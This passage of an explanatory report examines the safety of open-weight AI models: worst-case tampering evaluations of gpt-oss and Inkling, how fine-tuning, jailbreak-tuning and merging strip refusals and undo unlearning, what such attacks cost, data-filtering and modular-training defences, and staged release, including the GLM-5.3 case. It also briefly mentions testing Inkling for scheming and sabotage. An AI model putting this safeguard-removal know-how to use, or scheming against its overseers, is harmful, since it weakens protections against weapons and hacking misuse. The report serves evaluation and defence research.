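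Tampering could still matter for hacking despite this result. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misusing tools, managing time badly or giving up too early. Open models have since improved greatly in these areas, as Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones show. This result doesn't show how much targeted training would add to a model that capable.

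Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, all of which could make the worst case look milder than it is. They also compared models by score alone, although other factors, such as hardware requirements, affect how useful a model is to an attacker. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while R1 is several times larger. Far more people may be able to run one model than another with the same score.

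The comparison also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared the modified gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally performed better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and OpenAI's own follow-up tests found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Compared only with the models anyone could download a few weeks earlier, the modified gpt-oss would have looked like a modest advance.

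### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight.

Some of the advice improved the study. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, and it turned out that an earlier version had overstated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran every model. It also added training data for that skill, so that a poor score would be less likely to reflect a lack of practice.

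OpenAI disclosed much less when METR asked what result would count as High. It said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasons for them. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. The judgement that a model is below High may therefore depend heavily on one test, and outsiders cannot see how heavily.

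METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it said its conclusions did not change. The review's scope included only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review was a useful check of the method, but it did not replace a test in which an outsider tampers with the model and publishes the scores.

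### The Inkling assessment

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and audio. Later that month, it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes three layers of testing.

The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, many other kinds of misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages paired with innocent ones that looked similar. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

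Four outside organisations then had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on how the model should behave, and Handshake AI examined conversations about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. None of them found that Inkling added meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models or, where that was the relevant comparison, that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker. (For weapons and hacking the comparison of safeguards isn't worth much, given that people can remove them.)

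Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then reran the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

The conclusion may well be right, but it is hard to check. The account omits the scores, the names of the comparison models and the amount of training the compliant versions received. When Inkling came out, Willison remarked that its model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. The test was also narrower than OpenAI's. As Thinking Machines describes it, the extra training removed refusals but did not aim to improve the model's abilities in biology or hacking. The test therefore measured what Inkling already knew much more than what a determined group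 could teach it.

Thinking Machines went further than OpenAI in one respect. It treated a finding that Inkling does not extend dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient", and considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing abilities easier to use.

An assessment like this goes out of date quickly. Inkling 2 Small appeared on 5 November with 594 billion weights, up from its predecessor's 276 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 on a general index, 18 points above its predecessor, and reported a rise from 5% to 46% on one test of agentic work. The models are so different that we can learn very little about the new one from the July results for Inkling-Small. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company kept the weights closed at launch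 and planned to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

### What other developers report

Most developers of leading open-weight models report no tampering evaluation. Casper and colleagues, writing before Inkling's release, knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release.

A wider review for the research organisation RAND found much the same. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice suits closed models and misses risks particular to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" for open-weight models and compare it with what developers did for 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all of standards PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Stephen Casper is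 an author of both surveys, so they are not fully independent.

A developer may test more than it reports, but a buyer or a government cannot rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer also has little reason to volunteer a bad result.

Outsiders can do some of this testing once the weights are public, but most university groups cannot afford to further train a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas a developer has already paid for the computers and staff.

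### When small steps add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. The argument is sound for a single release, but over a series of releases it allows the total risk to rise gradually, and the amount each release adds can grow.

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, all ten have to succeed, and the best open-weight model gives a novice a 70% chance at each. The novice's chance of completing the project is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Five developers then release models in turn, and each model raises the chance at every step by five percentage points.

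| Release | Chance at each step | Chance of completing the project | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 2.8% | – |
| First | 75% | 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| Second | 80% | 10.7% | 5.1 points |
| Third | 85% | 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| Fourth | 90% | 34.9% | 15.2 points |
| Fifth | 95% | 59.9% | 25.0 points |

Every developer measures the same five-point improvement, yet the fifth release adds about nine times as much risk as the first. Over the five releases, the novice goes from near-certain failure to a better than even chance of success. If the test has a margin of error of five or six points, each developer might report no detectable difference from the previous release.

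The numbers are invented and the model is crude. Real steps are not independent, people can retry the ones that fail, and a novice also needs materials and equipment. But risk will tend to grow in this uneven way wherever many things all have to go right, as in laboratory work.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. In the example, a ceiling of 25% on the chance of completing the project would allow the first three releases and block the fourth. Developers could also keep one old model as a permanent reference, so the total drift stays visible. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also considers clear thresholds for open release necessary. OpenAI's High level is such a ceiling in principle, but it works poorly as a public standard while the numbers behind it stay private.

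Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, so if the fifth developer publishes anyway, the fourth may achieve only a short delay by holding back alone. But a few months can be valuable to people who are patching software, and a ceiling shared by several developers would produce a longer delay. Calling the fourth developer's restraint pointless is also somewhat circular, because the fifth will justify its own release by pointing to the fourth.

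The baseline for judging how much risk a model adds has already changed a lot. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than what was freely available on the internet. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. A month later it compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models instead of with the material freely available on the internet in 2024.

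### How these evaluations mislead

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive tampering. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used several case studies to show that these safeguards are very hard to test well, and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are.

Much of the difficulty in testing safeguards comes from the choice of fine-tuning settings. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to choose the data, the size of each adjustment and the length of training, and an attack that fails with one combination may succeed with another. Suppose only one of eight combinations defeats a safeguard. A tester who tries two at random will miss it 75% of the time and may report that the safeguard held. A tester who tries six will still miss it 25% of the time. An attacker can try all eight. Casper and colleagues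 note that even attacks with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Tests of safeguards are hard to compare when they measure training in different units. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent attackers have needed at most several hundred steps of training. Some of this contrast probably reflects real weakness in the safeguards, but one step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples in each batch, 300 steps amount to 9,600 examples, which is within the range that the inventors report. Two results are comparable only if both state the number of examples, the number of steps and the amount of computing used.

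A test can also be too narrow. Nearly all research on resistance to tampering has used fine-tuning, and safeguards that withstand one kind of attack have failed against others. For example, a safeguard that survives fine-tuning may fail after someone merges the model with another.

Clumsy tampering can also damage a model so badly that it fails every test, including those for dangerous abilities, and the tester may mistake the damage for safety. Wallace and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their compliant copy still did well on general science questions. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, because removing the refusals eliminates only the first kind. Web search can inflate a score if the answers are online, so OpenAI blocked sites that published solutions.

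The problem that outsiders will find hardest to detect is a safeguard designed around the test used to evaluate it. Many methods train a model to withstand a particular family of attacks, and a developer that then tests with the same family will get a misleadingly good result, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Casper and colleagues fear that, without common standards, developers will also have an incentive to do this deliberately. The best remedy is probably testing by a team that had no part in building the safeguard and chooses its attacks only after the model is finished.

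## Safeguards built into the weights

Filters and guard models (separate models that screen requests and answers) work only where someone chooses to run them, so a safeguard inside the weights is the only kind present in every copy. But Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any such safeguard, so a developer can only make removal harder. How much harder seems to depend largely on how early in training the developer acts.

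### Why refusals don't last

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusting the weights until a refusal becomes the likely answer. The model keeps whatever it had learned about explosives or viruses. Someone who wants that knowledge only has to train it to stop refusing, and a few harmful requests paired with helpful answers can be enough.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well the safeguards in 21 open-weight models withstand nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, varying the training settings. From each set of trials, they kept the version that complied most with harmful requests while losing no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model too damaged to answer properly is no use to an attacker. They graded compliance from 0 to 1 according to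 how specific and convincing the answers were. All 21 models had at least one tampered version that scored above 0.74. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests worded as jailbreaks.

### Training against simulated attacks

Five of those 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had hardened against attack. One of them came from TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for behaving well as it stands. TAR rewards it for behaving well after somebody has tampered with it:

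minimise  λ₁ · E[ L_resist(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_resist is small when the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous material, and E averages it over many simulated attacks. L_retain is small when the unattacked model is still good at everything else. The two λs set the balance between these two aims. The training program copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy briefly on dangerous text, measures how much the copy learned, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn less.

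TAR takes a lot of computing power, because every step contains a small training run of its own, and it has performed poorly in independent tests. Two outside groups, one of them Qi and colleagues, found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In *TamperBench*, it was as easy to break as the other methods tested. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that TAR's inventors had published, so a faulty reconstruction of the method can't explain the result. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train models against only a narrow class of attacks. They suggest training against a wider variety, or starting much earlier, during the main training run.

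### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove unwanted knowledge from a model after its main training. One of the most common, RMU, adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces near-random signals inside the network, while other text produces the same signals as before. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes the signals for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one.

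These methods can look excellent until someone tampers with the model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained a model with about a billion weights on data with medical documents removed, then applied RMU to a copy. They measured error on medical questions by how improbable each model found the correct answers. The RMU copy's error exceeded an ordinary model's by 3.7 times as much as the filtered model's did. They then fine-tuned the filtered model and the RMU copy on medical papers until both predicted such papers as well as the ordinary model did. The filtered model needed 100,000 tokens. The RMU copy needed only 50,000 more, perhaps a dozen papers, despite its much higher initial error.

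Even training on harmless data can undo safeguards built into the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, some unlearning methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can remove dangerous text from the training data before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of general text. An attacker then has no hidden knowledge to uncover and has to teach the model the subject.

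*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on several models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens and differing only in their training data. The researchers used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. Their filter sent any document with at least two of those terms to a small classifier for review. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged. These made up 8.42% of the documents, and many must have been ordinary biology.

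The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they saw all four options together, but that format is easy to exploit without knowing the subject. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

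O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

The team tried to go further by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixing the results into the training data. This backfired, as models trained on this material often did better on the dangerous questions, perhaps because they could learn the vocabulary even from incorrect biology.

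Anthropic's own filtering study found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, cut a model's accuracy on questions related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a one-third reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The arithmetic is right, but the model scored only 8.7 points above guessing without filtering, so its score couldn't fall much. The study found no significant drop in other abilities and left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. Its most useful lesson may be that developers can't judge a filter by its accuracy on examples and have to train a model on the filtered data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did better than the other classifiers on sample documents. But when the researchers added it as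 a second check on what a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than with no filtering.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in its model card for gpt-oss that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Casper and colleagues read the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues as showing that this filter was ineffective. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why, because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

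### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article on greenhouse farming may contain a single sentence about salmonella, and a document filter must keep or remove both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to mark individual tokens, again with medicine as the stand-in. They replaced each marked token with a placeholder and trained the model on what was left.

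The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

The token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions, although there was reason to fear that a model that had never seen medicine could not learn to do this. The document-filtered model generalised badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

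### Pushing the knowledge out during training

Even careful filtering leaves some related text behind, and a model can learn a subject from small amounts of text. Glarou and Jaggi therefore use some of the removed documents in their method, DETER. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. This is close to what Casper and colleagues had suggested. It uses one of the simplest unlearning techniques, which tends to damage a model when applied after training.

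At about a billion weights, the DETER model needed training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 230,000 for token filtering and 100,000 for document filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew with size, from three times at 113 million weights to twenty times at a billion. DETER's advantage was less impressive on medical exam questions, where, after a longer attack, the DETER model still scored lower than the document-filtered model but no lower than the token-filtered one. DETER also removed some of the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep.

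### Training knowledge into a part that can be removed

Each of these methods produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory that needs virology would have to get a different model, and the model's developer would have to pay for a second training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a method called GRAM to avoid this problem. Researchers at AE Studio, a software company, developed it with collaborators at Anthropic.

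GRAM adds small extra blocks of weights to each layer of the network, one block per sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it makes its predictions with both the main weights and the virology block. The resulting update always changes the virology block, but in the main experiment it changes the main weights only half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates mostly in the virology block. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a block at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it. Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes the blocks it wants to withhold. It can keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers. Because each block can be kept or deleted, one training run with four blocks gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

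Researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting the block of weights for a subject removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering the training data would have. A simpler approach did about equally well. It trains the model on filtered data, then teaches each sensitive subject to a small add-on that the developer keeps private.

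GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, which is closer to what developers face with text from the open web. The filtered model was still as capable in a forbidden subject as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the GRAM model. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as general text and lets the main weights learn it. In GRAM, the virology block has already begun to specialise, and it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar text. An earlier version of the method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), also handled labelling errors better than filtering did when used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

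The attack in this study was mild. The researchers fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and acknowledge that this represents a limited adversary. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would blur the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Anthropic nevertheless cited this research, three weeks after the paper appeared, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

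### Durability as a price

Steps and tokens mean little to someone deciding whether to release a model, but they convert into money. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at a third of its top speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the attack takes a little over ten hours and costs $42 at $4 an hour. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated about $50 from the reported running times. Both figures fit the "tens of dollars" that Casper and colleagues suggested earlier.

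Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than words and can help design new proteins. They trained the models without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences until they matched unfiltered models. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest model cost between $47 and $79.

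The table compares these results. The processor times in the four medical rows come from applying the same formula to Glarou and Jaggi's token counts.

| Safeguard | Weights in the model | Fine-tuning data | H100 time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2 seconds | Under 1 cent |
| Document filtering plus RMU, medicine | 1 billion | 0.15 million tokens | 3 seconds | Under 1 cent |
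| Token filtering, medicine | 1 billion | 0.23 million tokens | 4 seconds | Under 1 cent |
| DETER, medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 38 seconds | 4 cents |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | About 1 billion tokens | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |
| Document filtering, dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | About 10 hours | $42–50 |

Document filtering has both the lowest and highest figures in the table, under a cent and about $50. Model size explains only a small part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model can probably make much of that progress by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer hard questions, which requires knowing facts. Durability figures based on different endpoints therefore can't be compared,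 even when both are measured in tokens.

The computing bill is also only part of what an attacker pays:

cost of removal = skill and set-up + data + (number of trials × computing cost per trial)

Making a safeguard withstand more steps of fine-tuning raises only the cost of running those steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own result, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money. They expect the need for suitable data to be a bigger obstacle. They took their biology material from a collection of biology, chemistry and hacking texts and questions that cost over $200,000 to produce, and they guess that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. A dangerous set might be even harder to assemble. This argument is plausible for the practical knowledge of weapon-making, much of which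 nobody has written down in one place, but it fails for viral proteins because their sequences are in public databases.

Whatever the total, only one person has to pay it, because everyone else can download the result.

### What these methods can't reach

A filtered model can still use information missing from its training if someone supplies it in a document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave their models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That is fair for a single fact, but human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. If the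 same is true of large models, filtering would still limit what a model can do with a search engine, though Casper and colleagues know of no test of this.

O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. He argues that aggressive filtering may work for a time, but it won't keep working as models get better at reasoning about material users supply.

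Filtering is also much better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing unwanted behaviour. Removing toxic text from the training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, and has sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude or compliant takes no specialised knowledge, whereas the facts needed to grow a virus come from relatively few documents.

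Hacking is a harder case than biology. Finding a flaw to patch it takes mostly the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and that skill grows out of general programming, which no developer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Moonshot tried to limit hacking skill by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but none of these studies shows that a developer can do this without hindering defenders too much.

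The largest language model in these filtering and modular-training experiments has 6.9 billion weights, one 400th as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Up to that size, the trends are mildly encouraging because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as they grow. But Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the subjects they were meant to lack. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip past a filter. Attacks do cost more on larger models. An attack using the same 305 million tokens would cost about $4,200 in computing on a model with 690 billion weights, if all the weights were active for every token. The attacker would also need many linked processors and the skill to use them, which probably deters more people than the cost.

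### Judging a claim of durability

Suppose a developer announces that its new model withstands 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Someone deciding whether to rely on that claim can evaluate it in this order.

1. Find out which ability the safeguard covers and at what stage the developer built it in. A method applied after pretraining deserves much more suspicion, however ignorant the released model seems.
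2. Ask what counted as recovery. The best answer is a comparison with a twin model trained without the safeguard. At frontier scale a twin would be ruinously expensive, so pairs of smaller models, in several sizes, are a reasonable substitute.
3. Convert the steps into tokens, processor hours and dollars, and multiply by the number of trials an attacker might need. Forty trials at $50 come to $2,000.
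4. Price the data separately. If a suitable set is already public, count it as free.
5. Check that the testers also fine-tuned the model on harmless data, and that they gave the fine-tuned model relevant documents to read. A safeguard that has faced only one attack at a time has missed the combination that beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.
6. Look at who chose the attacks and how many settings they tried. TAR looked much stronger in its inventors' hands than in anyone else's.
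7. Look for losses in the neighbouring subject, such as ordinary biology for a virology filter, because an average over many subjects can hide them.

A developer that reports only that it filtered its data has not got past the first step. On the evidence so far, a claim that survives all seven steps would mean that a person without training skills or a specialised dataset could not restore the ability alone. A funded group might still be able to. OpenAI's assumed attacker has a seven-figure computing budget, which could pay for the *Deep Ignorance* attack at least 20,000 times.

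## Choosing a release channel and widening access in stages

If a funded group can train any safeguard out of the weights, the developer's strongest remaining control is over who gets the model, in what form and when. Several release channels exist between a closed service and a public download, and they differ in what the developer can monitor and revoke.

| Channel | What users get | What the developer sees | What it can take back |
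|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Answers, for a chosen few, sometimes with filters off | Every request and who sent it | All access |
| Monitored service | Answers, for anyone with an account | Every request, tied to an account | All access, and any faulty version |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training runs on the developer's machines | Requests, training data and the altered models | All access, including to altered models |
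| Approved download | The file, after an identity check | Names of the first recipients | Future downloads only |
| Public download | The file | A download count | Its own download page |

The developer loses most between hosted fine-tuning and approved download, because that is where the file leaves its machines.

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends training data to the developer, then adjusts and uses the model on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service under the name Tinker, believes this captures most of the benefits of openness. That seems about right for a company that wants a model tuned to its own products, but not for a hospital that can't send its records to anyone. A customer can also try to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers tampered with models through such services.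 The provider therefore has to screen the training data and test the altered models, which it can do because both are on its servers.

Özcan and colleagues would use approved download for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. They model this on medical archives such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to vetted researchers. But LLaMA was also released by approved download, and it leaked in 2023, so developers should probably use this channel only for models they could tolerate becoming public. For wider experiments, Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without handling its weights.

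### Three proposals for deciding who gets what

The most detailed proposal is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to groups with a developer's resources.
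- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards.
- **Societal resilience:** how much harm a society can prevent or absorb, for example through good software security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses a risk threshold when environment, threats and capability together outpace resilience. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge these four dimensions together rather than test each one separately.

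They set the threshold lower for open weights because, after publication, the developer no longer controls the environment the model runs in, and every kind of attacker gets access at once, including teams that can strip the safeguards and repost the model for everyone else.

Some invented figures illustrate how much lower the threshold might be for published weights than for a hosted service. Suppose society can tolerate a model that makes 0.2% of attempts at some crime succeed. If a service's filters and account checks stop nine attempts in ten, the developer can offer a model that would otherwise make 2% succeed. It can publish the weights only if the model makes 0.2% or less succeed without those protections. If tampering doubles what the model can do, the limit for published weights falls to 0.1%, a twentieth of the limit for the service. If the filters and checks stopped only four attempts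 in five, the service's limit would fall to 1%, which is five times the limit for unmodified weights instead of ten, so a closed developer with weak filters has little claim to a much higher threshold.

Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously fine-tuned versions, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. A model that crosses a red line in a field such as hacking or biology is in the red zone, and its developer suspends the release.

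The framework takes its red lines from a companion document and gives no figure for how much lower the open-weight thresholds should be. Tse and colleagues tie the threshold to the resilience of the society that receives the model, which is particularly hard to apply because a public download reaches every society at once. The least prepared society should arguably set the limit, but then hardly any powerful model would pass.

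Thinking Machines' staged path also accounts for resilience, which the company calls ecosystem readiness. Access might begin with a service for a limited group, widen to a monitored service for everyone and eventually reach open weights. Defenders with early access can find and patch weaknesses, and those who can fine-tune the model can build their own tools, as the winners of a US government contest in automated cyberdefence did. Safety researchers who can see the model's internal workings can study why its safeguards fail. Monitored public access is supposed to reveal patterns of misuse before the controls are removed.

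I would expect that last stage to miss the most capable attackers.

 People who know that the weights are coming can wait for them, and need not show their methods to a company that is watching.

The main difference is that Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds, whereas the other two proposals leave the judgement largely to the developer. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

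### What a developer has to settle in advance

Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should pause the rollout, or how to measure readiness. Neither of the other proposals answers these questions. A developer planning a single release can answer them by writing down five things before the first stage opens.

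1. What the stage is meant to find out, such as whether a fine-tuned copy can write working attacks on current browsers.
2. Which result would stop the release, as a number wherever possible.
3. How long the stage must last. CAISI's published assessments of recent Chinese models took between 7 and 34 days from launch, so a shorter stage will probably end before outsiders can report.
4. Who outside the company will see the results, and whether they can publish an objection.
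5. What has to improve before the next stage if the result is bad, since a dangerous ability doesn't go away while the developer waits.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, as Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks. "Selected security partners" would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, according to the announcement quoted by traeai. Tse and colleagues, who use the release as their example of staging, list wider access through Z.ai's service as the next step but give no date. Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

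By 6 September the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads, or about 45,000 a day. It also listed 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones.

In early testing, Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) worked with two universities and six Chinese security teams to look for flaws in real software. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Android, Windows and macOS among the affected systems.

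Two weeks was far too short to fix the flaws. When news.baeke.info (2026) described the launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept 2,383 under embargo. Software makers would have had to fix about 170 a day to clear that backlog before the weights came out. Some fixes may already have been on the way, but most of the flaws were presumably still unfixed when the model that had found them became available for anyone to download.

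It is much less clear what Z.ai learned from its safety evaluation. The model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the two-week review. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the training is part of the weights, and simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's simulated attempts. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. That was 20 days after the weights came out, too late to affect the decision to release them.

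Z.ai kept one condition for the public version of GLM-5.3. IT之家 reports that a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, while smaller hosts and private users need no review. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as MIT, a standard licence with no such condition.

According to the model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from later training. That training raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a group with comparable skill, data and computing power could have attempted something similar. The framework recommends judging a model by its worst-case ability. By that standard, GLM-5.2 was considerably more dangerous than its own scores suggested, and the most important release decision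 may have been the one to publish its weights in June.

### Technical half-way forms

Engineers have proposed several ways to let people run a model on their own machines without giving them a file they can freely use.

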